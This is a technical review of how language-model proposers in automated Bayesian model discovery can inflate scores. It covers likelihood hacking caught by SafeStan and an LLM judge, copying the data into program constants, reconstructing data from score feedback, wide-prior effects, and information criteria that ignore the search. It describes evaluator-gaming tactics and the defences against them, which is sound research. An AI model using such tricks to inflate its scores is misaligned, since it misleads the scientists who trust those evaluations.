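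In a separate 12-step run, the language model GPT-5.2 judged each program instead. It labelled 5 of 9,203 programs as likelihood hacking. In three cases the judge was confident enough to trigger a penalty of 100 nats, and the other two programs kept their rewards. One penalised program added log(1 + exp(−d × n)) under the name "data_structure". With d = 3 tosses and n at least 1, this bonus is below 0.05 nats, so the judge can catch a term that barely changes the score. It is harder to tell how many hacks the judge missed.

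The sum over eight datasets flagged none of the 420 programs sampled under the judge and none of the 218 sampled under SafeStan, against 11 of 961 in runs without a gate. At the ungated rate, a sample of 218 would contain about 2.5 failures on average and none about 8% of the time, so SafeStan's result could be luck. The judge's result is less likely to be luck, but the judge penalised only three of 9,203 programs, so it had few chances to change what the proposer learned. Karwowski and colleagues claim in their abstract that SafeStan suppresses likelihood hacking under optimisation pressure. In the body of the paper, they claim only that the gates ran during training and rejected programs, which is all these results support.

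### What the restrictions cost

To find out how many ordinary models SafeStan would exclude, Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 distinct Stan models from public sources and used a language model to translate each one into SafeStan. It left 315 unchanged and made minor mechanical changes to 406, so 62% were compatible. The researchers ran the original and translated versions of these models and checked that the results matched. The compatible share ranged from 49% in PosteriorDB, a benchmark collection, to 88% in statistician Michael Betancourt's case studies.

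Of the 442 incompatible models, 164 used improper priors, which do not integrate to a finite value. A discovery system loses little by excluding these, because a model with an improper prior has no valid marginal likelihood. Another 40 were mixtures, which Stan users normally write with `target +=`. Replacing the improper priors with wide proper ones and adding a mixture operator would raise the compatible share to a projected 79.5%. The mixture operator is particularly important for automated discovery, because AutoStan's best model for data with outliers was a mixture that the current SafeStan would probably reject.

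The 62% could be too low, since the translator may have missed workable versions of some rejected models. It could also be too high. The translator's instructions give as an example of a minor change passing the program a second copy of the observed data as an ordinary input, so that it can compute their mean before observing them. The theorem sums over datasets with the inputs held fixed, so it gives no protection when an input is a copy of the data. For this reason, the evaluator in a discovery system should decide what the inputs are.

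Many of the banned constructs have legitimate uses. Modellers write custom priors as score terms, for example, and some nested models need to observe a variable more than once. Karwowski and colleagues accept that their rules would be needlessly strict for a trustworthy modeller, but argue that a search for higher scores can exploit any exception.

That reply is persuasive for programs that a machine writes and a score selects. The theorem also permits a compromise, because it allows any new operator that turns proper distributions into proper distributions. Once someone proves this for a mixture operator, every proposer can use the operator safely. The approach takes more work for the 109 models that need specialised likelihoods, such as those for hidden Markov models or censored survival times.

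### Other checks on machine-written models

Another design keeps scoring out of the program. *Stochastic Summaries* (Stanek and Murali, 2026) presents Tali, a language for tree-shaped data such as nested expressions. Tali has no observe statement, so its programs can only generate data, and the compiler calculates the probability that a program would generate each item in the dataset. A program's probabilities across all possible items add up to at most one, so it cannot add an arbitrary bonus to its score. A type system limits how programs may call themselves, which keeps the number of random choices behind each item finite and allows exact calculation. If several sequences of choices could have produced the same item, Stanek and Murali can use a lower bound for the marginal likelihood, which does not overstate it. They left out observe because they wanted to learn generators, not to prevent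 gaming, and Tali does not handle the continuous measurements that most statistical models describe.

Most other recent checks look for mistakes. *RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025) checks each statement as a small language model writes a PyMC program. It verifies that the distributions exist, that parameter names, types and values are valid, and that the program defines each variable before using it. If a statement fails, the model rewrites it. The finished program must then pass at least five of seven diagnostics, most of which concern how well the fitting algorithm worked. *AI4BayesCode* (Zou, Jiang and Chen, 2026) has a language model assemble fitting code from tested components, and checks that the statistical model matches the user's description and that the code runs properly. Neither system tests whether a program's total mass is one. A constant bonus leaves the posterior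 unchanged, so diagnostics of the fitting algorithm would not reveal it.

Conversely, a normalised program can be a poor model, and passing a code check can create false confidence in it. *Calibration, Not Compilation* tested whether language models could repair programs with statistical errors that were invisible in the code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 75% of the programs when told only that the statistical model might be wrong, but 25% when told that all unit tests had passed. These percentages rest on few attempts, though the harm from unit-test feedback was also significant across language models. A discovery loop that reports SafeStan's result to the proposer could have the same problem if the proposer takes a pass to mean that the model is good.

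### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem concerns exact likelihoods, but computers work with rounded numbers that can overflow. Even an exact likelihood can be infinite at isolated points. Suppose a safe program draws a standard deviation from an exponential distribution, then observes a measurement under a bell curve with that standard deviation, centred on zero. The program is normalised, but its density at zero is infinite. In theory, a continuous measurement has zero probability of being exactly zero, but real measurements are rounded and often are.

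Most systems also estimate the marginal likelihood instead of calculating it, and Karwowski and colleagues expect new attacks that exploit errors in the estimates. Proven bounds could replace some of these estimates. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024) pursues this approach for discrete programs.

The rules also govern only how a program uses its data variables, not where the constants in its code came from. A proposer that has read the data can therefore copy data values into the program as constants, and the program will still be normalised.

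## Marginal likelihoods inflated by priors and by approximation

A proposer that has seen the 20 coin tosses (14 heads and 6 tails) can raise its score without breaking any rule of the safe language. The simplest way is to write 0.7 into the program as the chance of heads. That model is normalised, and it gives the observed sequence a log probability of −12.22, against −13.86 for the fair coin. For the same tosses, the ratio in favour of a biased coin rises from 1.3 under the uniform prior to 5.2.

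The proposer can also set a separate probability of heads for every toss, 1 where the coin came up heads and 0 where it came up tails. This program gives the observed sequence probability 1 and every other sequence probability 0. These probabilities sum to one, so the program is a valid model, and its likelihood ratio over the fair coin is 2²⁰, or about a million.

| Chance of heads in the program | Log marginal likelihood (nats) | Ratio over the fair coin |
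|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | −13.61 | 1.3 |
| Posterior from these tosses, reused as the prior | −12.55 | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | −12.22 | 5.2 |
| One constant per toss, copied from the data | 0 | 1,048,576 |

A normalised model written before the data arrive can only rarely score much higher than the true model. For example, if someone had written the copying program before tossing a fair coin, the tosses would have matched it about once in a million attempts.

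In Bayesian model comparison, the prior over models can supply the missing correction. There are 1,048,576 copying programs, one for each possible sequence. If the whole family starts with the same prior probability as the fair coin, each program gets about a millionth of it, which cancels the ratio of a million and leaves the odds even. A search that gives every candidate program the same prior weight omits this correction.

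Karwowski and colleagues use a separate term, "evaluator-hacking", for gaming that leaves a program normalised. Their GPT-5.2 judge could apply that label but never did. This is only weak evidence that such programs are rare, because on a dataset of three tosses, adding a free score term could raise the score far more than copying the data could.

### Spikes on the data and very wide priors

With continuous measurements, copying the data can raise a model's score without limit, because a narrow enough bell curve has an arbitrarily high density at its centre. For 20 measurements drawn from a standard bell curve, the true model scores about −1.42 nats per measurement, or −28 in total. If the program instead specifies that 1% of measurements come from one of 20 narrow bell curves, each centred on an observed value with a standard deviation of one millionth, the density at each observed value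 is about 200 and the total score is about 106 nats.

The safe language permits this program because it is a properly weighted mixture. The program also predicts well, losing only 0.01 nats on each new measurement. Fresh data expose it because its 134-nat advantage disappears there, whereas the bonus from an unnormalised program can persist. Leave-one-out scores do not expose it, because the copied values stay in the code when the parameters are refitted.

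An evaluator can limit the gain by scoring the probability of each recorded value instead of its density. A length recorded as 1.37 stands for the interval from 1.365 to 1.375, whose probability cannot exceed one. For values recorded to two decimal places, this caps the gain over the honest model at about 6 nats per measurement.

Very wide priors have the opposite effect. Suppose 25 measurements have a known standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.6. One model sets the true mean to zero. The other leaves it unknown, with a bell-curve prior centred on zero with standard deviation τ. With n measurements averaging x̄, the ratio of marginal likelihoods in favour of the unknown mean is

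(1 + nτ²)^(−1/2) × exp[(nx̄²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²)]

| Prior standard deviation τ | Estimated mean | Ratio in favour of an unknown mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.577 | 14.8 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.600 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.600 | 0.018 |

From τ = 10 onwards, the estimate and the predictions hardly change. The ratio keeps falling because a wider prior puts less probability near 0.6, and it soon favours a mean of zero, even though the average is three standard errors from zero. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, or Bartlett's paradox when the focus is on the width of the prior.

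A proposer that gives a flexible model a very wide prior makes the simpler rival look well supported. This inflation is easy to miss because wide priors look cautious. The same problem affects a repair from the work on safe languages, which replaces improper priors with very wide proper ones. This makes a model normalised, but the width is arbitrary, and each tenfold widening lowers the log marginal likelihood by about 2.3 nats per parameter.

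### What the proposer knew when it wrote the model

In Large Language Bayes, the language model writes programs from only a description of the problem, so the frequency of each program can serve as a prior. The frequency-weighted average of all these programs is a normalised model fixed before the data are used. It can therefore only rarely score much higher than the true model, however many programs the language model might write.

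That guarantee fails once the data enter the prompt. An ideal proposer that reads the data would write each program with probability equal to its posterior probability. Weighting those programs by their marginal likelihood, as ModelSMC does, would then count the data twice, turning a true Bayes factor of 5 into 25.

A proposer that sees only the scores can still recover the data. Suppose it starts from the fair coin and changes the chance of heads on the first toss to 0.9. The score rises by 0.59 nats if that toss was heads and falls by 1.61 if it was tails. After 20 such trials, one per toss, the proposer can reconstruct the whole sequence and write the copying program.

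Data can also leak in through the description. Domke invented new problems and datasets for his tests because a language model has probably seen the standard ones in training, and he warned against reusing his problems with models trained after April 2025, when the paper became public. The user can leak data too. In one of Domke's three coin prompts, the user says the penny is quite bent, and the final answer shifts accordingly. That is legitimate if the user looked at the penny, but a user who calls it bent after seeing 14 heads counts the tosses twice.

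### A high marginal likelihood and good predictions

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that even with a reasonable prior, the marginal likelihood differs from what most users want to know. It measures how well a model predicts the data from its prior, whereas someone choosing a model for forecasting needs to know how well it predicts new data after it has been fitted.

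They explain the difference with an approximation for a model with one parameter:

marginal likelihood ≈ best-fit likelihood × (posterior width / prior width)

The ratio of a parameter's posterior width to its prior width is the Occam factor. It penalises a model whose parameter could have taken many values that the data then ruled out. A constant written into the code has no prior width, so it incurs no penalty.

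Lotfi and colleagues show the consequence with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves whose mean function gives the expected curve before any data. They replaced the usual constant mean with a small neural network trained to maximise the marginal likelihood. The learned mean overfitted the training points, and predictions outside the range of those points were poor and overconfident. The network's weights set the prior mean, which does not appear in the Occam factor, so nothing constrained them. A proposer does the same thing when it tunes constants in a program to raise the program's marginal likelihood.

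The marginal likelihood can also favour a model that is too simple. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, then compared a nine-frequency model with a three-frequency one, using a standard bell-curve prior on every coefficient. The three-frequency model had the higher log marginal likelihood, 53.8 against 28.9, although it missed the shape of the curve. The nine-frequency model predicted better after about 50 points, but its poor early predictions kept its log marginal likelihood lower until there were 297 points. A prior that shrank the high-frequency coefficients removed the conflict, which showed that the low score came from the original prior rather than the number of frequencies.

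Their partial remedy is the conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the first m − 1 terms of the sum over data points:

log p(yₘ, …, yₙ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The early points now update the prior without counting towards the score, so an overly wide prior lowers the score much less. Lotfi and colleagues found that this score tracked the accuracy of image classifiers more closely than the marginal likelihood did. They also say that optimising it can still lead to overfitting, because the later points then guide the fit too.

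ICLR Blogposts' later *On Bayesian Model Selection* disputes how far this criticism goes. It agrees that the marginal likelihood is rarely the right score for choosing a predictive model, but treats the conditional marginal likelihood as closely related to cross-validation. It distinguishes a model that stays wrong however much data it is given from one with a badly placed prior, which more data can correct. On small datasets, these two faults can affect the ranking in opposite ways, and every score the post considers could fail in a toy regression. The post also recommends dropping the assumption that all models are equally likely beforehand, which is the same assumption that lets the copying program win.

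*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) defends the marginal likelihood using PAC-Bayes theorems, which bound a fitted model's error on new data, though it describes the debate as far from concluded. A high marginal likelihood tightens some of these bounds. However, the standard theorems require a prior chosen independently of the training data, so they would not cover a prior centred on 0.7 after the tosses. The defence therefore supports using the marginal likelihood to compare models fixed in advance, but offers little support for a search that has already used the data.

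### Two ways to write one model

Even with a sound prior, the error in an estimated marginal likelihood can depend on how the proposer happened to write the program. Xu (2026) measured this in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* using the eight-schools model, a textbook example that estimates an effect θⱼ for each of eight schools. The effects vary around a common mean μ with standard deviation τ, both unknown.

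A centred program draws each θⱼ directly from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. A non-centred program draws a standard normal variable zⱼ and sets θⱼ = μ + τzⱼ. The two programs define the same model, so their marginal likelihoods are identical. Xu checked the equivalence at 200,000 points and found no discrepancy beyond rounding error.

The usual estimate is a variational lower bound. It replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q over the unknown quantities u, and satisfies

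log p(y) = E[log p(u, y) − log q(u)] + KL(q ‖ posterior)

where E averages over draws of u from q. Software can estimate the first term on the right, which is the bound. The second is the bound gap, the amount by which the bound falls short. If q consists of independent bell curves, it fits the centred program badly. When τ is small the school effects must all lie close to μ, and when τ is large they can spread out, so the posterior has the shape of a funnel. The non-centred variables are much closer to independent.

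The true log marginal likelihood, which Xu calculated by numerical integration, is −31.31. The bound was −31.61 for the non-centred program and −33.41 for the centred one. Large Language Bayes weights each program by the exponential of its bound, so it would give the same model 6.1 times as much weight in the non-centred form as in the centred form.

Domke's published procedure is more accurate. It matches the mean and covariance of q to samples from the posterior, then averages K draws inside the logarithm:

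E[log (1/K) Σ p(uₖ, y) / q(uₖ)]

The table gives the ratio of weights, non-centred over centred, for both choices of q.

| Draws K | Independent bell curves, eight schools | Matched covariance, eight schools | Matched covariance, 64 simulated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.08 | | |
| 20 | 3.38 | 1.93 | 8.89 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 1.54 | 4.45 |
| 2,000 | 2.20 | 1.29 | 3.19 |

Domke used 25 draws, so the row for 20 is closest to practice. More draws help slowly because the ratios p(u, y)/q(u) are heavy-tailed, so a few very large values dominate the average. With independent bell curves and the centred program, 100,000 draws carried about as much information as 2 to 12 draws from the true posterior. Matching the covariance captures linear relationships between the unknowns but not the funnel.

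Apart from sampling noise, a lower bound does not overstate a model's own marginal likelihood, but a bound far below the true value shifts weight to rival models. With independent normal distributions and 2,000 draws, the centred program scores −32.12. Eight of the nine simpler models that Xu tried have true values between −32.12 and −31.31, so they would outrank the eight-schools model even though the data support each of them less.

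The best of these rivals, at about −31.46, would also beat the centred program under the published procedure, which scores the centred program at −31.98 with 20 draws. But the rival's true marginal likelihood is lower by a factor of only 1.16, which is close to a tie. On eight schools, the published procedure can reverse a comparison only when the true ratio is below about two. The risk is greater in larger models, as the column for 64 groups shows.

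Xu also bounds the total effect on the weights. If Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest bound gaps among the candidates, at most a fraction tanh(Δ/4) of the weight ends up on the wrong models. This limit is 16.6% for the published procedure with 20 draws on eight schools, assuming the rivals have exact scores. Domke's analysis had already found that equal gaps cancel and only uneven ones matter. Xu adds that the unevenness comes from the way language models usually write programs. In 360 programs for three problems, Claude Opus 5 never used the centred form and GPT-4o mini always did, leaving aside programs that fitted neither pattern, while GPT-5.5 split about evenly. Xu did not run these programs through the full procedure, so the counts show how often each form occurs but not how often it changes a conclusion.

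Stan can create a similar error. Modellers often write a prior for a positive quantity by restricting a bell curve centred at zero to positive values. Stan does not double the density to account for the missing half, so each such prior lowers the model's log marginal likelihood by 0.69 nats. Domke calls this safe because it can only lower a score, but acknowledges that it probably reduced the weight of some good models. A model with five such priors would be underweighted by a factor of 32 relative to a model with none.

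### Rewriting programs and improving the estimates

Xu generates the alternative form of a program from a template, checks numerically that it defines the same model, and scores the program by the higher of the two bounds. Always using the non-centred form would not be enough, because in Xu's tests the centred form had the tighter bound for hierarchical models of counts and of yes-or-no outcomes, and for schools with precise measurements. Using the higher bound raised the centred eight-schools program's score from −32.12 to −31.33, so all eight rivals again scored below it.

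The template covers only models with this mean-and-spread structure, and any other program keeps its old score. Xu considered detecting equivalent programs by comparing the data they simulate, but a statistical test could hardly tell a bell curve from a slightly heavier-tailed distribution. Merging those two by mistake would remove a comparison that scientists care about.

Tightening one bound can also make a comparison worse. If the lower bounds on two models' log marginal likelihoods are 10 and 9 nats too low, the log ratio is wrong by one nat. Correcting only the first makes it wrong by nine. Using upper bounds as well as lower bounds would avoid this, because an evaluator could see which rankings the remaining error might reverse. Lotfi and colleagues describe annealed importance sampling, which moves gradually from the prior to the posterior and can supply both bounds. It is hard to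 apply to large neural networks, but most models in automated discovery are far smaller. Better estimates would not lower the copying program's score, because its marginal likelihood really is 1.

### Fixed priors, sensitivity analysis and stacking

Yuh and colleagues set priors by fixed rules for each type of coefficient, which stops the proposer from centring a prior on the data. The proposer can still write 0.7 as a constant, or widen a prior tenfold by writing 10a where the model needs a. Fixed rules can also be wrong. The nine-frequency model lost to the three-frequency one under a rule that gave every coefficient a standard normal prior.

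Sensitivity analysis recalculates the score under a range of priors. In the example with 25 measurements, the ratio falls from 14.8 to 0.018 as the prior widens, so no single value should be trusted much. The analysis can also find the highest ratio that any prior could produce, because a marginal likelihood is an average of the likelihood over the prior and cannot exceed the likelihood's largest value. No prior on the coin's bias can push the ratio over the fair coin above 5.2, and no prior on the unknown mean can push the ratio in the measurement example above 90. If this maximum is modest, the evidence is modest whichever prior is chosen. This check cannot catch the copying program, which has no prior to vary.

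Stacking drops the marginal likelihood as the basis for weighting models. It chooses weights wₖ, which are positive and sum to one, to maximise the leave-one-out score of the combined forecast:

Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | all the data except yᵢ, model k)

Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, apply stacking to programs that a language model writes from a description. "M-open" means that none of the candidate models is true. Weights based on marginal likelihood then tend to collapse onto one wrong model, even when others predict about as well. Each term in the stacking objective conditions on all but one data point, so a wide prior has little influence.

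Bhide and colleagues tested the method on forecasts of losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires in US counties, with 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing. A language model wrote 250 programs for each hazard.

| Hazard | Largest weight, marginal likelihood | Largest weights, stacking | Test score, marginal likelihood | Test score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
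| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Stacking spread the weight over two or three models, and the forecasts were about equally accurate. This suggests that near-certainty in one model was unwarranted, but three tasks with ten test counties each are too few to show that the new weights measure uncertainty correctly.

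The method also keeps some of the old scores' weaknesses. Bhide and colleagues penalize moving away from the weights based on marginal likelihood, and they estimate each leave-one-out term with a variational bound. Stacking can avoid the dependence on how a program is written, but in this version the penalty and the bound may both bring it back. The penalty seems to have mattered little for hurricanes, where the model that previously had all the weight ended up with almost none.

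Stacking, like any leave-one-out score, would also reward a program with probability spikes at the observed values. Bhide and colleagues avoid this because their proposer, like Domke's, writes every program before it receives any data.

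## Information criteria that do not count the search

AIC adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter that the software fits, and BIC adds log n. Neither adds a penalty for choosing which parameters to include. The coin example involved little choice, because the only alternative to the fair coin was a coin with one unknown bias. An automated search usually compares many models of the same size, and picking the best of them is another way of fitting the data, which neither penalty accounts for.

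### Fifty predictors of pure noise

Suppose a dataset has 100 observations of an outcome and 50 possible predictors, all of them independent random noise. A search fits 50 regressions with one predictor each, keeps the best, and compares it with the empty model, which has no predictors and is correct.

Even a useless predictor improves the fit slightly. In large samples, −2 times the log likelihood falls by Z², where Z is a draw from a standard bell curve. The predictor beats the empty model if Z² exceeds the penalty. Under AIC, a given noise predictor does so with probability

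P(Z² > 2) = 0.157

The search goes wrong if any of the 50 beats the empty model, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − 0.157)⁵⁰ = 0.9998

With 100 observations, BIC's penalty for adding one predictor is log 100, or 4.61. A given noise predictor raises twice the log-likelihood by more than this with probability 0.032, so the best of 50 independent noise predictors does so with probability 1 − 0.968⁵⁰, or about 80%.

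Extended BIC, which Jiahua Chen and Zehua Chen proposed in 2008, adds a penalty for choosing among models. In its strictest form, the added penalty is twice the log of the number of models with the same number of predictors, here 2 log 50, or 7.82. The total penalty is then 12.43, and the best of 50 exceeds it only about 2% of the time.

| Criterion | Penalty | Chance for one noise predictor | Chance for the best of 50 | Correlation needed to pass |
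|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2 | 15.7% | 99.98% | 0.14 |
| BIC | 4.61 | 3.2% | 80% | 0.21 |
| Extended BIC | 12.43 | 0.04% | 2% | 0.34 |

The last column shows the drawback of stricter penalties. Extended BIC will miss a real predictor if its sample correlation with the outcome is below 0.34. More data lower this threshold. They also make ordinary BIC stricter, but it would need 250,000 observations to match extended BIC's 2% false-positive rate. The extra penalty in extended BIC works like a prior that gives the 50 one-predictor models together the same probability as the empty model. The same correction cancelled the advantage of the programs that copied the coin tosses.

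*Principled model selection for stochastic dynamics* (Gerardos and Ronceray, 2025) derives the same 0.157 probability that AIC accepts a given superfluous term, here for equations of noisy motion, and shows that longer recordings do not reduce it. The paper proposes a criterion called PASTIS, which penalizes each term by log(n₀/p) nats, where n₀ is the number of terms in the library and p is the error rate the user will accept. With 50 terms and p = 0.001, the penalty is 21.6 points per term on AIC's scale. In simulations with known equations, PASTIS recovered the exact equation almost every time once it had enough data. AIC kept adding superfluous terms, and BIC needed much longer recordings than PASTIS to recover the equation.

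### Degrees of freedom spent on searching

The statistician David Freedman described a similar problem in 1983. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random noise and regressed one column on the other 50. He then ran a second regression using only the predictors that were significant at a lenient 25% level. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, traces the problem to feeding the results of one procedure into another that uses the same data.

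A rough calculation, which treats the predictors as exactly uncorrelated, gives the size of the effect. About 12 or 13 predictors survive the first regression. In the second, they explain about 37% of the variance, and about five of them pass the usual 5% test. The same number picked at random would explain about 13%, and fewer than one would be expected to pass. The parameter count in the second regression includes the survivors but not the predictors that Freedman had already dropped.

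*Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (2010) repeats the exercise with AIC on 1,000 simulated datasets. Each has 40 rows and 20 noise predictors, giving 1,048,576 possible regressions. If each predictor had a 0.157 probability of being selected, the model with the lowest AIC would contain about three of them on average.

Degrees of freedom put a number on the missing charge. Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, uses the standard definition

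df = (1/σ²) Σ Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

where yᵢ is a data point, ŷᵢ is its fitted value and σ² is the variance of the noise. The sum measures how closely the fitted values follow the noise in the data. For a regression on p predictors chosen in advance, it equals p.

The definition also covers procedures that choose their own predictors, which Jianming Ye studied in 1998 using the term generalised degrees of freedom. Ye found that, when the predictors are uncorrelated noise, keeping the best k uses as many degrees of freedom as the expected sum of the k largest values of Z². Keeping the single best of 50 uses about 6.5, so the selected regression has only one slope but fits the noise as much as a regression with six or seven fixed predictors. At AIC's rate of 2 points per degree of freedom, the penalty should be about 13, close to the extended BIC penalty of 12.43, which is derived differently.

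Tibshirani defines search degrees of freedom as a procedure's degrees of freedom minus the number of predictors it selects. In one simulation with 20 observations and 10 predictors, a search over all subsets selected slightly fewer than three predictors on average but used about nine degrees of freedom. With 100 uncorrelated noise predictors, the search degrees of freedom can reach nearly 50.

The lasso is a regression method that selects predictors and shrinks their coefficients towards zero. Its degrees of freedom equal the average number of predictors it keeps, because the shrinkage exactly offsets the degrees of freedom that selecting adds. A discovery loop that refits each program by maximum likelihood has no such offset. To measure its degrees of freedom, an evaluator would have to rerun the whole search on many altered copies of the data.

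### Parameters that escape the count

A proposer can also lower the parameter count directly. If it writes the coin's best-fitting bias, 0.7, into the program as a fixed number, the fit stays the same, but AIC (26.43) and BIC (27.43) both drop to 24.43 because no parameter is left to count. The lead over the fair coin under BIC grows from 0.3 points to 3.3. In the regression example, a proposer could make all 50 noise predictors beat the empty model by fixing the slopes at their best-fitting values.

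A fixed number in a model can be legitimate. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) presents DisCo, a system in which a language model writes models of human decision-making. One of its best models fixes two probabilities at 0.7 and 0.3. These describe how the experiment moves participants from one stage to the next, so they do not need to be fitted. BIC does not count fixed numbers as parameters, so its penalty would be the same if the proposer had tuned these two to the data.

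Even an honest count of fitted parameters can mean very little. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gives a formula with one parameter, α, that can reproduce any dataset:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) arcsin √α)

Boué stores the data in the digits of α by rescaling the values to lie between 0 and 1, rounding each to τ binary digits, and joining the digits into one number. In the simplest version, multiplying that number by 2^(xτ) and dropping the whole-number part removes the first x values, so the next one can be read off. The sine formula does the same with a smooth curve. Steven Piantadosi published a similar one-parameter formula in 2018.

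Storing 1,000 values at 8 binary digits each requires an α with about 8,000 binary digits, or 2,400 decimal digits. The penalty for α is 2 points under AIC and 6.9 under BIC. The formula captures no pattern in the data, so its predictions beyond the stored values are worthless. When standard software fits α, the amount of data it can store is limited because a double-precision number holds only 53 binary digits, enough for six such values. This limit disappears if the proposer can write a long string of digits, or a list of the values, into the program.

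### Charging for the whole program

The minimum description length principle charges for everything in a model, including its form and its constants. Imagine sending a dataset to someone who already knows the modelling language. The message contains the program, H, followed by whatever the receiver needs to reconstruct the data, D, with its help. The total length is

L(D) = L(H) + L(D | H)

With an efficient code, the second part of the message is −log p(D | H) nats long. The best program gives the shortest total message. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) argues for this approach because information criteria count a formula's parameters but ignore its structure.

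For the coin programs, suppose the fair coin is the default and takes 0 nats to state. A bias written to one decimal place has nine possible values, so stating it takes log 9, or 2.20 nats. The copying program contains a 0 or a 1 for each of 20 tosses, which takes 20 log 2, or 13.86 nats.

| Program | Constants (nats) | Data (nats) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 13.86 | 13.86 |
| Chance of heads 0.7 | 2.20 | 12.22 | 14.41 |
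| One constant per toss | 13.86 | 0 | 13.86 |

Writing in 0.7 no longer shortens the message, and the copying program only matches the fair coin's message length, even before counting the rest of its code. With 140 heads in 200 tosses, 0.7 would save 16.5 nats and still take only 2.20 nats to state, so the shortest message would rightly include it.

The same accounting applies to the 50 noise predictors. Specifying which one was selected adds a penalty of log 50, or 3.9 nats, which matches extended BIC's added penalty after halving to the log-likelihood scale. The best-fitting noise predictor typically improves the log likelihood by only about 3 nats, too little to offset the penalty.

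Symbolic regression, the automated search for formulas that fit data, is where researchers have developed these scores furthest. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, scores a formula by

L(D) = −log p(D | θ̂) + k log n + Σ log cⱼ + Σ (½ log Iᵢᵢ + log |θ̂ᵢ|) − (p/2) log 3

Here k is the number of symbols in the formula, n is the number of different symbols it uses, cⱼ are any whole numbers in it, and θ̂ᵢ are its p fitted parameters. Iᵢᵢ measures how sharply the fit worsens when parameter i changes. A sensitive parameter needs more digits, so it receives a larger penalty. Boué's α would receive an extremely heavy penalty, because changing its thousandth digit alters the data it reproduces.

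Some description-length scores are easier to game. The survey *Are you sure?* (2026) describes one for polynomials that adds half of log N per parameter, where N is the number of data points. This is the same penalty as BIC's, so the score does not account for the search. *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (2026) uses a language model to propose equations and a separate score to choose among them. The score adds a penalty for each symbol, plus a fixed number of bits for each constant. A very long constant could therefore encode data without increasing the penalty, unless the evaluator rounds constants to the precision those bits allow.

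Desmond applied his score to the expansion of the universe. The software generated every formula up to a set size from eight basic symbols and fitted each one to two datasets, 32 measurements based on the ages of galaxies and 1,590 supernovae. On both datasets, the standard equation of cosmology scored worse than formulas with fewer symbols, by 7.12 and 4.91 nats. Desmond does not conclude that the standard equation is wrong. The better-scoring formulas behave almost identically to it over the range of the data, so their advantage comes mainly from being shorter. When data are limited, a penalty for complexity can reject a true but longer formula.

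### A code fixed in advance

The code has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. In Desmond's score, tan(x) has a shorter code than sin(x)/cos(x) if the language includes a symbol for tan. If a proposer may add symbols after reading the data, it could define one that means "the observed sequence of tosses", which would reduce the copying program's code length to almost nothing.

The principle offers a strong guarantee when the code is fixed. If no program's code is the beginning of another's, the quantities e^(−L(H)) add up to at most one over all programs, so they act as a prior. Suppose every program is also normalised and has all its constants written in. Then the probability that any program's log-likelihood, minus its code length, exceeds the true model's log-likelihood by t nats or more is at most e^(−t), or about 5% for 3 nats. The bound covers every program that could be written,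 so it holds however many the proposer tried and whether or not it had read the data.

Extended BIC lacks this advantage because it needs a count of the alternatives. A language model that reads a table with 50 predictors and proposes a single regression has submitted one candidate, but it may have picked the predictor that looked best. If the count came from a log of submitted programs, the search penalty would be 2 log 1, which is zero. An upper limit on the count may be enough, since each tenfold increase adds only 2.3 nats.

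The ranking of formulas still depends on the choice of code. Desmond also searched for formulas describing inflation, the rapid expansion of the very early universe. When the complexity penalty was based on symbols, exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))) ranked first, though Desmond considers it unlikely to come from a sensible physical theory. He then replaced that penalty with one learned from a catalogue of published theories, and more plausible formulas ranked highest. But physicists may have kept some of those theories because they fitted earlier versions of the same measurements, so the code may not be fully independent of the data.

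### Language models searching under AIC and BIC

In *CosmoAgent*, Alexander, Gouskos and colleagues (2026) had eight language models search for alternatives to the standard theory of cosmic expansion. Each model selected 1,000 candidate theories from options that a fixed program generated, and separate software derived the equations, fitted them and scored them by AIC. Of the 8,000 candidates, 1,099 had a better AIC than the standard theory, the best by 3.3 points. The standard theory had a better BIC than each language model's top candidate, by at least 7.7 points.

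The best theory has two more parameters than the standard one and lowers −2 log likelihood by 7.3. A single useless two-parameter extension, chosen in advance, would lower it by at least that much about 2.6% of the time. With 27 independent extensions of this kind, at least one drop that large would be more likely than not. The number of independent extensions in this search is hard to estimate. Seven of the eight winners reduced to the same known theory, quadratic quintessence, so 8,000 is far too high. But physicists had already discussed quintessence in response to recent measurements from the same survey, and the language models may have learned of it from those discussions.

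Alexander and colleagues state that neither criterion adjusts for the search, and they do not claim to have found evidence against the standard theory. They also ran 250 proposals on data simulated from that theory, and none had a better AIC than the theory itself. This is mildly reassuring, but one simulated dataset cannot show how often a search of 8,000 proposals would produce a false lead.

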